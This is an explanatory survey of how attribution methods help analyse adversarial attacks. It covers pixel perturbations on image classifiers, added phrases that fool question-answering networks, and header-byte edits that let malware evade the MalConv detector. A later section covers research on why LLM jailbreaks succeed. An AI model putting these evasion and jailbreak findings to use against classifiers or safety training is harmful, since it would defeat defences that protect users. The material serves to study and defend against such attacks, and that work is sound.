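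Amich and Eshete caution that the accuracy of LIME and SHAP varies between models and datasets, and that LIME's linear surrogate may fit random forests and extra trees badly. SHAP's values for one digit differed by about 1% on average over 100 runs. They also warn that attackers can manipulate explanations. Some attacked programs had high precision even though the classifier still detected them, particularly with logistic regression and the tree-based models. The researchers give two possible reasons: a few harmful changes can spoil an attack, and the explanations may be inaccurate.

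### When changes depend on each other

Restoring one feature at a time can also mislead. Suppose the attacker lowers both x1 and x2 by 1, from (2, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 1):

| Changes made | Score | Effect | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| x1 only | 3 | −2 | No |
| x2 only | 3 | −2 | No |
| Both | 2 | −3 | No |

Each change alone lowers the score by 2, but together they lower it by 3 instead of 4, because once x1 is 1, lowering x2 takes only 1 point off the product. Either change would have been enough for the evasion, but neither seems responsible when the analyst restores one feature at a time, because the score rises only from 2 to 3, which is still below the threshold. The analyst discovers that either was enough only by restoring both together or by making each change alone.

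Integrated gradients from the original input assigns −1.5 to each change. The Shapley value of each change is also −1.5, the average of its effect when it comes first (−2) and when it comes second (−1). The contributions add up to the total effect of −3, but they don't show that each change was sufficient on its own.

An attacker who wants a harmless input flagged could do the reverse and raise x1 and x2, moving the input from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 1). Either change alone raises the score only from 2 to 3, while both together raise it to 5. Each change again gets half the credit, +1.5, but this time undoing either one defeats the attack.

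*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) gives the example of a rejected credit card application. The model's score is 0.2, and a higher salary and a higher age together raise it to 0.95. The change in age has a larger effect after the salary has changed, so the researchers compute the Shapley value of each change, starting from the original application. Salary accounts for 53.3% of the increase and age for 46.7%. The exact calculation requires a score for every combination of changes, so 10 changes require 1,024 scores, regardless of how many features the input has.

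*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren et al., 2020) measures the interaction between two changes as their joint effect minus the effect that each has without the other. In the first example, the attacker's progress is the drop in the score, so the interaction is 3 − (2 + 2) = −1, which means that the changes partly duplicate each other. In the reverse attack, progress is the rise in the score, so the interaction is 3 − (1 + 1) = +1, which means that the changes reinforce each other. If the attacker made further changes, the measure averages each effect over combinations of them.

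Calculating this for every pair of pixels would take far too long, but the researchers prove a shortcut for the average over all pairs:

average interaction = 1/(n − 1) · average over i of { [v(all) − v(all except i)] − [v(i alone) − v(none)] }

Here n is the number of changes, and v is the attacker's progress with only the listed changes in place. The first square bracket is the effect of restoring change i, and the second is the effect of making only that change. In the evasion above, these effects are 1 and 2 for each change, so the average interaction is −1.

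Analysts can test for interactions among an attacker's n changes with about 2n runs of the classifier. For each change, they undo it while keeping the others, then make it alone on the original input, and compare the two effects on the score. A difference shows that the change interacts with others, but equal effects do not rule out interactions, since positive and negative ones can cancel.

In experiments with four image networks, perturbations with stronger average interactions tended to work less well against other networks. The researchers suggest that these perturbations fit one network too closely. Strong interactions may therefore mean that an attack exploits peculiarities of a single model, but testing the attacked input on other models is a more direct way to check.

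### How pixel changes combine in image attacks

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, studied how the parts of an image perturbation work together. They calculated the Shapley value of each pixel's change, using the original image as the baseline. Their score was the margin, for the reasons given in the previous section.

An image has too many pixels for an exact calculation, so the researchers divided each pixel's change into many small, equal steps. They applied random subsets of these steps to the image and used the gradient to estimate the effect of one more step. This brings the calculation close to integrated gradients with the original image as the baseline. If each pixel has many steps, applying a random half of them leaves almost every pixel about half changed, so the sampled images lie near the straight line from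 the original to the attacked image. The result can differ from the Shapley value of each pixel's whole change, for the same reason that the two methods disagreed about min(x1, x2).

They then merged neighbouring pixels with strong interactions into larger groups, which they call components. Their measure for a group is its Shapley value when its pixels always change together, minus the sum of the pixels' separate Shapley values. This is less direct than the measure for pairs, because the separate values already include a share of the joint effects. The measure is always zero for a group that contains every change. In the example with x1 and x2, it is −3 − (−1.5 − 1.5) = 0, even though the changes interact. The measure can therefore show how a group's credit depends on changes outside the group, but not how all the changes work together.

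The components often did not match anything a person would recognise. In a photograph of a girl, one component covered her neck, her hair and other areas with no obvious connection. An analyst may therefore be unable to give every part of a perturbation a meaningful name.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues measured which regions of an image an attacker most needs to change. They divided each image into an 8 by 8 grid and calculated how much smaller the required perturbation became when the attack could change each region. They compared an attack that minimises the overall size of the perturbation with one that minimises the largest change to any pixel. The important regions were similar for both attacks, with an average overlap of 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 means identical. The regions with large perturbations overlapped less, at 0.47 to 0.67. Each average covers only 10 images. In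 the photograph of the girl, the second attack changed the whole image about equally, but the important regions were mainly on her face.

The researchers also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, using three sizes of a standard image network called ResNet. For each component, they determined whether it lay mostly on the object or the background. They also removed it from the perturbation and checked whether the true class's logit or the target class's logit changed more:

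| Photographs and network | On the object: ordinary | On the object: adversarially trained | Mainly affects true class: ordinary | Mainly affects true class: adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 63.8% | 80.8% | 62.8% | 77.9% |
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 69.0% | 78.6% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 84.9% | 58.2% | 82.8% |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 90.4% | 34.9% | 55.3% |
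| Everyday objects, ResNet-34 | 66.2% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 63.1% |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 89.2% | 31.6% | 48.2% |

Both shares were higher for the adversarially trained network in all six comparisons. Attacks on these networks worked more through the object, and more by reducing the evidence for the true class than by creating evidence for a wrong one. In the ordinary networks, 31% to 44% of components lay mostly on the background, even though the researchers had cropped the photographs to the objects. This fits the idea that ordinary training leaves a network reliant on cues outside the object, which an attacker can exploit.

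The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. Each network was attacked with perturbations made specifically for it, so the attacks differed as well as the networks. The bird classifiers distinguished only 10 species. The measure in the last two columns also ignores the direction of each change, so a component that raised the true class's logit would count the same as one that lowered it.

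## Finding the weak cues that an attack exploits

Knowing which changes fooled a classifier may not reveal the weakness that made them work. To find that weakness, an analyst can compute attributions for many ordinary decisions and look for irrelevant features that get a lot of credit, as "Posting" did in the newsgroup classifier, and important features that get almost none. Either pattern suggests a way to fool the model. The analyst can test it by making the suggested changes, along with comparable changes that should not fool the model.

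Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this approach most fully, on three question-answering networks. Language models have since replaced such networks, so the accuracy figures are outdated, but the test design is still useful.

### Questions about pictures

The first network answers questions about photographs by choosing among the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data. It got 61.1% of the validation questions right. The researchers used integrated gradients to divide the probability of each answer among the words of the question. Their baseline was the same picture with an empty question, so the contributions measure what the question added to a guess from the picture alone. They left out cases where the network gave the same answer to the empty question, because the contributions are then uninformative.

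Even with empty questions, the network kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, so it answered about 27% of all questions correctly from the picture alone. The words that received the most credit were often generic, such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often received very little.

If these attributions are right, replacing a noun should often leave the answer unchanged. The researchers replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low attribution, such as "childhood" or "tweet". On average across ten such nouns, the network gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, although most of the altered questions no longer made sense.

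They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the network still kept more than half of its original accuracy. Empty questions already gave 44.3%, which makes this result less striking.

The attributions also imply that adding generic words should change answers. The researchers used high-attribution words to write three phrases that barely affect a question's meaning, such as "in not many words". Placing one of them before every question lowered accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%, depending on the phrase. An attacker who could choose whichever phrase worked for each question would have lowered it to 19%. As controls, the researchers used three phrases that also barely affect the meaning but contain words with low attribution, such as "answer this for me". These lowered accuracy to between 49.8% and 55.7% individually, and to 46.9% if the attacker could choose among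 them for each question.

### What the control phrases add

A heat map of the words with the most credit does not by itself show that the network depends on them, and people can think of a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. Adding the phrases tested a prediction based on the map, which could have turned out to be wrong.

The fall to 19% may be partly because the network had rarely seen questions that open with an extra phrase, so any such phrase might confuse it. The control phrases measure this effect. They lowered accuracy by 14.2 percentage points, while the phrases with high-attribution words lowered it by 42.1. The difference of 27.9 points depends on which phrases the researchers added, as expected from the attributions.

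The controls are imperfect because they are shorter on average. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and accuracy was 32.5% with the first and 49.8% with the second, so length alone does not explain the difference. Another limitation is that the researchers wrote all the phrases by hand, which left them some freedom to choose ones that worked well.

### Questions about tables

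The second network, Neural Programmer, answers a question about a table by choosing a short sequence of operations, such as selecting the first row or the largest value. Mudrakarta and colleagues explained each choice separately, again using an empty question as the baseline and leaving the table unchanged.

When asked which nation had earned the most gold medals, the network selected the operation "first", and "gold" was the question word that received the most credit for this choice. The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. The network's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on tables with altered row orders. The original test set could not reveal this weakness because its tables were often in a convenient order.

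Words such as "not" and "same" also triggered operations, so the researchers put them into phrases that add nothing to a question:

| Network | Original accuracy | Phrases with high-attribution words | Control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, three phrases of each kind | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables, two phrases of each kind | 33.5% | 5.6% | 27.1% |
| Tables, all four attack phrases | 33.5% | 3.3% | not tested |

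The best-known result, the fall to 3.3%, used four attack phrases, but the control used only two. More phrases give an attacker more chances to succeed, so the fairer comparison is between 5.6% and 27.1%, which is still a large difference.

The weakness also matters when nobody is attacking. People often leave out words such as "a", "at" and "the" when they type a search, and deleting such words lowered the accuracy to 28.5%.

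### Predicting when someone else's attack will work

The third network searches a paragraph for the answer to a question. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that such networks often fail when someone adds a sentence to the paragraph that resembles an answer but does not answer the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 100 of these attacks and noticed that the attacks tended to fail when the added sentence left out a question word that the network relied on.

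They then analysed 1,000 attacks on questions that the network answered correctly without the added sentence. Of these, 508 fooled the network. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with high attribution, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% in the remaining cases.

These percentages imply that about 400 attacks lacked such a word and about 600 had one. Predicting failure for the first group and success for the second would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. The attributions therefore helped only modestly to predict the outcome.

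This analysis also has no equivalent of the control phrases. A sentence that lacks an important noun probably resembles the question less overall, which could make it less likely to fool the network regardless of that noun's attribution. Comparing such sentences with ones that lack a low-attribution noun would help to show whether attribution or overall resemblance explains the result.

The researchers turned some failed attacks into successful ones by putting the missing word back. In one case, a sentence about a ranking in New Zealand did not fool the network, but a version that kept the question's word "Australia" did. But in three of their five published examples, they also placed the new sentence at the start of the paragraph, so the word may not be the only reason those attacks succeeded.

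### A follow-up with questions from blind people

In *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, Halbe (2020) repeated the phrase test with questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Halbe computed the attributions on one network and tested the phrases on two others, including Pythia, which had won a 2018 competition on this kind of question. The strongest phrase lowered Pythia's accuracy from 53% to 38.2%, close to its 35.4% accuracy with empty questions. With this phrase, Pythia classified 97% of the questions as unanswerable, up from 58%.

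The attributions from one network thus helped to attack another, but this study provides weaker evidence about why the phrases worked. "Answer this for me", a control phrase in 2018, lowered Pythia's accuracy to 46.3%, close to the 42.3% for "in not many words". Halbe lists "this" as a high-attribution word, so the phrase can't serve as a control here, and the study has no other control phrase.

Pythia also lacked one of the earlier weaknesses. It usually answered "unanswerable" when Halbe replaced some of a question's words with low-attribution words that changed the question's meaning. One model may therefore rely on a weak cue that another model for the same task does not use.

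### A malware detector that relied on file headers

*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) looked for weak cues in MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and estimates the probability that it is malicious. The paper considered two baselines for integrated gradients, a file full of zeros and an empty file. MalConv treats zeros as real content, and it gave the zero-filled file a 20% probability of being malware. It gave the empty file, which consists entirely of a special padding value that no real byte can have, a score of zero, so with that baseline the contributions explain the whole score.

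A Windows program begins with several headers that tell the operating system how to load it. In the malicious program that the researchers plotted, two of these headers had the largest total contributions to MalConv's decision. Bytes in an older header, kept for compatibility with DOS, also contributed, although modern Windows ignores almost all of that header. The program's code section had a large total too, so the researchers went too far in concluding that MalConv had learned nothing meaningful from it.

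To test the weakness, the researchers changed only bytes in the old header, choosing the changes to lower the malware score. MalConv then classified 52 of 60 malicious programs as harmless. This is clear evidence that MalConv's score depends on bytes that don't affect what a program does.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the attributions had identified an unusually vulnerable part of the file. Demetrio and colleagues did not make similar changes in a part with low attribution, and such changes might also have worked. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) reports that adding bytes to the end of a file evaded MalConv in up to 60% of cases. The two rates are not directly comparable because the attacks differed, but MalConv was clearly vulnerable outside the headers as well. The old header also did not make the largest total contribution, so the experiment did not test the strongest prediction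 from the attributions.

The finding suggests a simple repair in which a defender replaces the old header, which hardly matters, with a standard one before running the detector. This would remove one weak cue but not MalConv's reliance on others. Detectors can also use expert-designed features instead of raw bytes. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a later survey of attacks on malware detectors, a model with 2,381 such features was the state of the art in traditional malware detection at the time.

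### When the output is a sequence

Large language models make it harder to decide which score to explain. They write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each step is a classification, with one logit for every token in the vocabulary, but a response consists of many steps, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The log-probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the sum over these steps:

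log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

An analyst can explain one term of this sum or all of it, and can give credit to the model's own earlier words or only to the prompt. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict an adjective such as "noir", but an analyst who asks which part of the prompt led to "noir" should find "black". To do this, the analyst keeps the model's earlier words fixed and divides the credit among the words of the prompt.

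Nguyen measured how much the results of integrated gradients depend on which tokens can receive credit, using a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own words received 29% of the total and the question only 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Someone investigating an attack could wrongly conclude from this that the prompt hardly mattered. When Nguyen kept the model's own words fixed, only about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens stayed the same.

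The ranking also depends on whether the analyst explains a token's logit, log-probability or probability. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means the same order.

Completeness can also fail in practice. The model in this experiment sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and the selection can change suddenly along the path from the baseline to the input. Gradients do not capture these jumps. The median completeness gap was 56% of the change in score with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Holding the selection of experts fixed reduced the gap with 200 steps to 17%. The usual advice to add steps until the gap closes may therefore not work for such models. The rankings were still useful, since removing highly ranked tokens lowered the score more than removing random ones for 91% of the tokens that Nguyen explained.

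LIME has a different problem with generated text. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing individual tokens severely damages the grammar and produces inputs unlike ordinary text. The paper therefore adapts LIME to treat whole sentences as features. This should keep the altered copies more natural, but it can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

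In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) describe methods that don't require choosing a single token to explain. One measures how strongly each input token affects the model's whole probability distribution for the next token, and another measures its effect on the model's confidence. They removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct next token fell. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the better of their methods significantly outperformed the best existing method they tried, though sometimes by a small margin. Integrated gradients did best in one of the other two. These methods explain only the next token, not a whole response.

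### Explaining successful attacks on language models

In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. The simplest way to find the responsible parts of a prompt is to remove one token at a time and see whether the model refuses again, much like the restoration test for images. *SoK* (2025), a study of causality in language model security, measured the effect of removing a token on a scale where 1 means that the attack always fails. Removing a single token had an effect of up to almost 0.7 for prompts that an algorithm had optimised token by token, but at most 0.15 for fluent prompts written with the help of a language model.

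A fluent attack may therefore not depend on any single word. Its parts can be redundant, as in the toy example, where either of two changes was enough. In that case, testing whole sentences or groups of words is more likely to be informative.

Attribution requires a score to explain. A convenient one is the margin at the first token of the response, which is the logit of a word that usually opens a helpful answer minus the logit of a word that usually opens a refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, applied integrated gradients to this margin in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Words that gave instructions or formatted the request had higher attributions than the words that made it harmful. When the model went on to give a harmful answer, the highest attribution in the first group was on average 3.5 times the highest in the second.

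That ratio was almost as high, at 3.3, when the model eventually refused, so it does not explain why the model failed. These models usually begin with a word such as "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, so explaining that word reveals little about the outcome.

Yang and colleagues obtained better evidence by forcing the response to begin with a single word about safety. This reduced harmful answers to openly harmful requests from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another. The start of the response therefore affects what follows, even though the model's usual first word does not show whether it will refuse. A refined version of this defence was much less effective against jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks may prevent a model from recognising the harm.

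The same problem affects attacks hidden in images. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, studied models that accept both text and pictures and convert a picture into a sequence of image tokens. They blanked out short runs of these tokens in an attacked picture. Blanking out a run usually made little difference to the attack's success, but for a few runs it stopped the attack. The other runs act as a control, because they show that blanking out part of the picture is not enough by itself to stop the attack.

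Zhang and colleagues then used gradients to find the most influential image tokens, about 5% of the total, and blanked them out. In one set of attacks on three models, this lowered the average success rate from more than 90% to less than 2%. The method worked less well when an attack left the first word of the response unchanged. When they used the gradient of only that word's score, 30.9% of these attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.9% of attacks that changed the first word. Using the gradient of the model's internal state instead lowered the 30.9% only to 24.6%.

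Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, look inside the model for the cause of a jailbreak's success. They compare a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal state into components that people can often interpret from the texts that activate them. The method sets one component at one token to its value in the refused request, recalculates which change would do most to restore the refusal, and repeats this until the model refuses. Recalculating after every step accounts for interactions between the changes.

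In a Llama chat model, about six changes on average were enough to restore the refusal, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In one case, two changes were enough. The first strengthened a component that responds to harmful requests, and the second weakened one that responds to harmless coding requests. This suggests that the jailbreak had made the request look like an ordinary programming task.

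Such an explanation is causal in the sense that making the changes restores the refusal, but other sets of changes might do the same. The components can also be hard to interpret. When Kumar and Ahuja explained the same jailbreak at an earlier stage of the model's processing, the last change strengthened a component that responds to harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely. Their main tests count a refusal as restored when its first token matches the first token of the original refusal. This shortcut is reasonable for many chat models but would be unreliable for the reasoning models that Yang and colleagues studied.

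Finding an internal cause does not necessarily lead to a fix. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) traces how information flows through an older Llama model for 30 pairs of prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when they rerouted more of the computation, while fixed properties of the network of routes did not predict success. The attacks were difficult to block by changing selected components because the model spreads the relevant information over many components.

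## What attribution maps show about small pixel changes in images

Most of the weak cues in the previous section are easy to name, such as a generic question word or a file header. Attacks on photographs rarely leave such a nameable cue, because they typically change almost every pixel by an amount too small to see. Even an exact attribution of such an attack may therefore be little help in explaining why it worked.

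### Ten thousand tiny contributions

Suppose a margin is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, as in the linear example in the first section, but with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the margin, each pixel adds 0.001 and the margin rises by 10. With the original image as the baseline, integrated gradients correctly attributes 0.001 to each pixel, so the map is a single colour.

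Restoring pixels is no more informative. If the attack raises the margin from −6 to 4, restoring a 10-by-10 square of pixels lowers it only to 3.9. The classifier returns to the right answer once the analyst restores more than 4,000 pixels, and it doesn't matter which ones. In text, by contrast, when an attacker changes a single word, restoring that word is enough to correct the classifier's answer.

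The attack works because the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights. If every pixel value instead rises or falls by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the margin typically changes by only about 0.1. The two perturbations are equally large, and both can look like noise.

The attack is even harder to see in an attribution map of the attacked image if the map is computed from a black baseline. A pixel with a value of 0.5 contributes 0.05 or −0.05 to the margin, and the attack changes that contribution by 0.001, or 2%. Maps of real networks often change much more, because their gradients differ from one image to the next.

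### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a trained network would be sensitive to such faint changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the network relies on faint patterns, which they call "non-robust features", because they help it classify ordinary images. In their usage, a feature is a function of the whole image, such as how furry it looks, not a single pixel or patch.

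For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a pattern f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees with the label when the attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the pattern's average agreement is 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by 2. The pattern helps on ordinary images, but under attack its average agreement is −1.5, so it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using the pattern, because training measures only accuracy on unattacked images.

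Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images. For each photograph, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically in its last layer before the logits. They then gave the adjusted image the photograph's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified the original test photographs well and also resisted attacks.

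As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The new network was again accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. Resistance therefore depended on the patterns that the adversarially trained network used, not just on rebuilding the images.

In a second experiment, they altered each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then changed its label to that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". In one version, all images from the same original class received the same wrong label. A new network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of the original test photographs correctly, although relying on their visible content would have led it to the wrong class every time. It must have learned something about real cats from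 the perturbations.

This could also explain why attacks on one network often fool others, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical reply from 2020, accepts that the patterns are useful for prediction and not just accidents of one training set. It suggests that people may miss them because human vision is less acute, or because people cannot grasp fine detail that extends across a whole image.

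### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

One objection is that the perturbations in the second experiment may have contained faint traces of ordinary, robust patterns. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with randomly chosen wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that traces are a less likely explanation when each class always gets the same wrong label. In that version, their networks followed the perturbation more often than the visible content.

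Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks don't use predictive patterns at all. He built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still favoured the true class. He then tested whether these perturbations fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them:

| Perturbation | Also fools a new network | New network follows the perturbation | New network follows the visible content |
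|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limited per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limited per pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limited in overall size | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limited in overall size | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns describe networks trained on the relabelled images and tested on ordinary photographs. These networks learned a good deal from the perturbations made by standard attacks but almost nothing from those made by Nakkiran's attacks, even though Nakkiran's attacks fooled the original network more than 98% of the time. The table also narrows the reply to Goh, because networks followed the perturbation more often than the visible content only when the attack limited the perturbation's overall size.

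Nakkiran also built a task without fragile patterns, in which a network has to tell black images from white ones. The images had slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. The network was robust after one pass through the training data. But after it had learned almost all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its decision on almost every test image, so the vulnerability came from memorising errors.

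Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never claimed all attacks exploit useful patterns. If some do, fixing the faults Nakkiran describes will not make a network safe. They also acknowledged in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a fragile pattern in the data need not affect every model, since some network designs may be unable to learn it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that the original experiments covered only supervised learning, and extends the comparison to self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from images without labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has dimensions, so the patterns interfere with each other. On this account, a perturbation could succeed through this interference without resembling anything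 that predicts the class.

### Noise in the map or in the model

Gradient maps of ordinary image networks often look like scattered speckle. The attribution method may have added the speckle, and smoothing the map would then improve it. But if the network uses faint patterns that people cannot recognise, some of the speckle is accurate and smoothing removes it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which force explanations to look sensible can hide patterns that matter to the model. They also argue that making explanations both readable and faithful requires considering how the model was trained.

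If changing only a network's training makes its attribution maps cleaner, the attribution method alone cannot have caused the noise. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) summarise several studies that made this comparison, including Etmann and colleagues (2019) and Chalasani and colleagues (2020). Adversarially trained networks had sparser gradient maps, meaning that fewer pixels received most of the credit, and the highlighted pixels matched visible objects better.

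This is good evidence that much of the speckle comes from the model. It doesn't prove that the speckle corresponds to useful patterns, because a network that has memorised wrong labels can also have large, irregular gradients. In both cases, the map correctly shows that the network is sensitive to those pixels. The attribution method can still add errors, for example if integrated gradients uses too few steps.

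Adversarial training also doesn't give an analyst a readable explanation of the attacked network. It produces a different classifier, which may no longer use the patterns that the attack exploited.

### Why adversarial training makes maps sparser

Two linear classifiers show how resisting attacks can lead to sparse maps. The first has 10,000 weights of size 0.1, as above. The second has 100 weights of size 1, and the rest are zero. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01, the margin can change by at most 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights. That is 10 for the first classifier and 1 for the second.

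If both classify the training images equally well, adversarial training favours the second, whose gradient map highlights 100 pixels instead of 10,000. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, favours neither, because that sum is 100 for both. An attack limited by Euclidean distance would also affect both margins equally.

Lunk and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. They studied a form of adversarial training that penalises the network if its score can change much within a small distance of a training input. As the number of training examples and neurons grows, and the permitted perturbation and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss. Among these classifiers, training selects those that minimise

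∫ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ dμ(x) + α · [f]_B

The first term adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries for each input x and averages the totals over the data distribution μ. The second term measures the complexity of f as the smallest weight-decay penalty needed to represent it with a one-hidden-layer network of unlimited width. The constant α is the limiting ratio of the weight decay to the size of the permitted perturbation. Penalising absolute values tends to make many of the gradient's entries exactly zero, which is also how Lasso selects features for LIME.

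The researchers also measured gradients in much deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute gradients and brought more entries close to zero. On CIFAR-10, this happened even when the permitted perturbation was small enough to keep accuracy close to that of ordinary training. As expected from the two linear classifiers, neither weight decay nor adversarial training with a Euclidean limit made the gradients sparser on a separate measure.

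The proof does not cover deep networks or the original form of adversarial training. It applies only to plain gradients, and Lunk and colleagues leave integrated gradients to future work. A sparse map also might not highlight the object, because the second linear classifier could rely on 100 pixels in a corner of the background.

In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs and divided the average attribution inside the outline by the average outside it. The ratio was higher for adversarially trained networks with five of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients but not guided backpropagation. With integrated gradients, the main difference was lower attribution to background pixels.

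This agrees with the earlier finding that components of attacks on adversarially trained networks lie more often on the object. However, Moayeri and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to the background. Santos and colleagues question the statistical significance of that result because it was reported without uncertainty estimates, but they also note that the experimental conditions differed considerably. Whether adversarial training directs a network towards the object is therefore less certain than its effect on sparsity.

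### Training for steadier maps

A sparse map may still be unstable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to random noise. But it also made them change more for a given change in the network's output, so two images with nearly the same logits could have noticeably different maps.

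To reduce this problem, they added a step to adversarially trained networks that blurs the output of an early layer. The blur suppresses abrupt changes inside the network, which would otherwise make its gradients fluctuate. For integrated gradients, they obtained these results:

| Images | Training | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Instability relative to output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
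| Clothing | Ordinary | 0.77 | 7.26 |
| Clothing | Adversarial | 0.83 | 9.19 |
| Clothing | Adversarial with blur | 0.82 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.61 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.71 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial with blur | 0.71 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, ten classes from ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.63 | 5.56 |
| ImageNette, ten classes from ImageNet | Adversarial | 0.66 | 5.60 |
| ImageNette, ten classes from ImageNet | Adversarial with blur | 0.67 | 5.57 |

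The blur kept almost all of the gain in sparsity and recovered part of the lost stability, but in this comparison the ordinary networks were still the most stable by this measure. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.9% to 80.5%, while raising accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3%.

The researchers also showed gradient maps side by side to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Of these students, 58% found the map from the blurred network easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from the adversarially trained network without blur, and 15% chose the one from the ordinary network. These preferences measure readability, and the ordinary network's noisy map may be just as accurate if that network does rely on scattered pixels.

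### Separating attacked images from clean ones

A program may be able to detect an attack from an image's attribution map even if people can't interpret the map. The simplest approach is to train a second classifier on attribution maps. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* first found larger attributions on clean images than on attacked ones in a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers then computed maps for 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images and held out a fifth of them for testing. A random forest trained on the rest correctly classified between 99.81% and 99.87% of the held-out maps as clean or attacked, depending on which target class the attacker chose.

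These figures come from a single attack, the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient. The detector was trained on examples of this attack at the same strength, so it may have learned the traces of this method rather than those of attacks in general.

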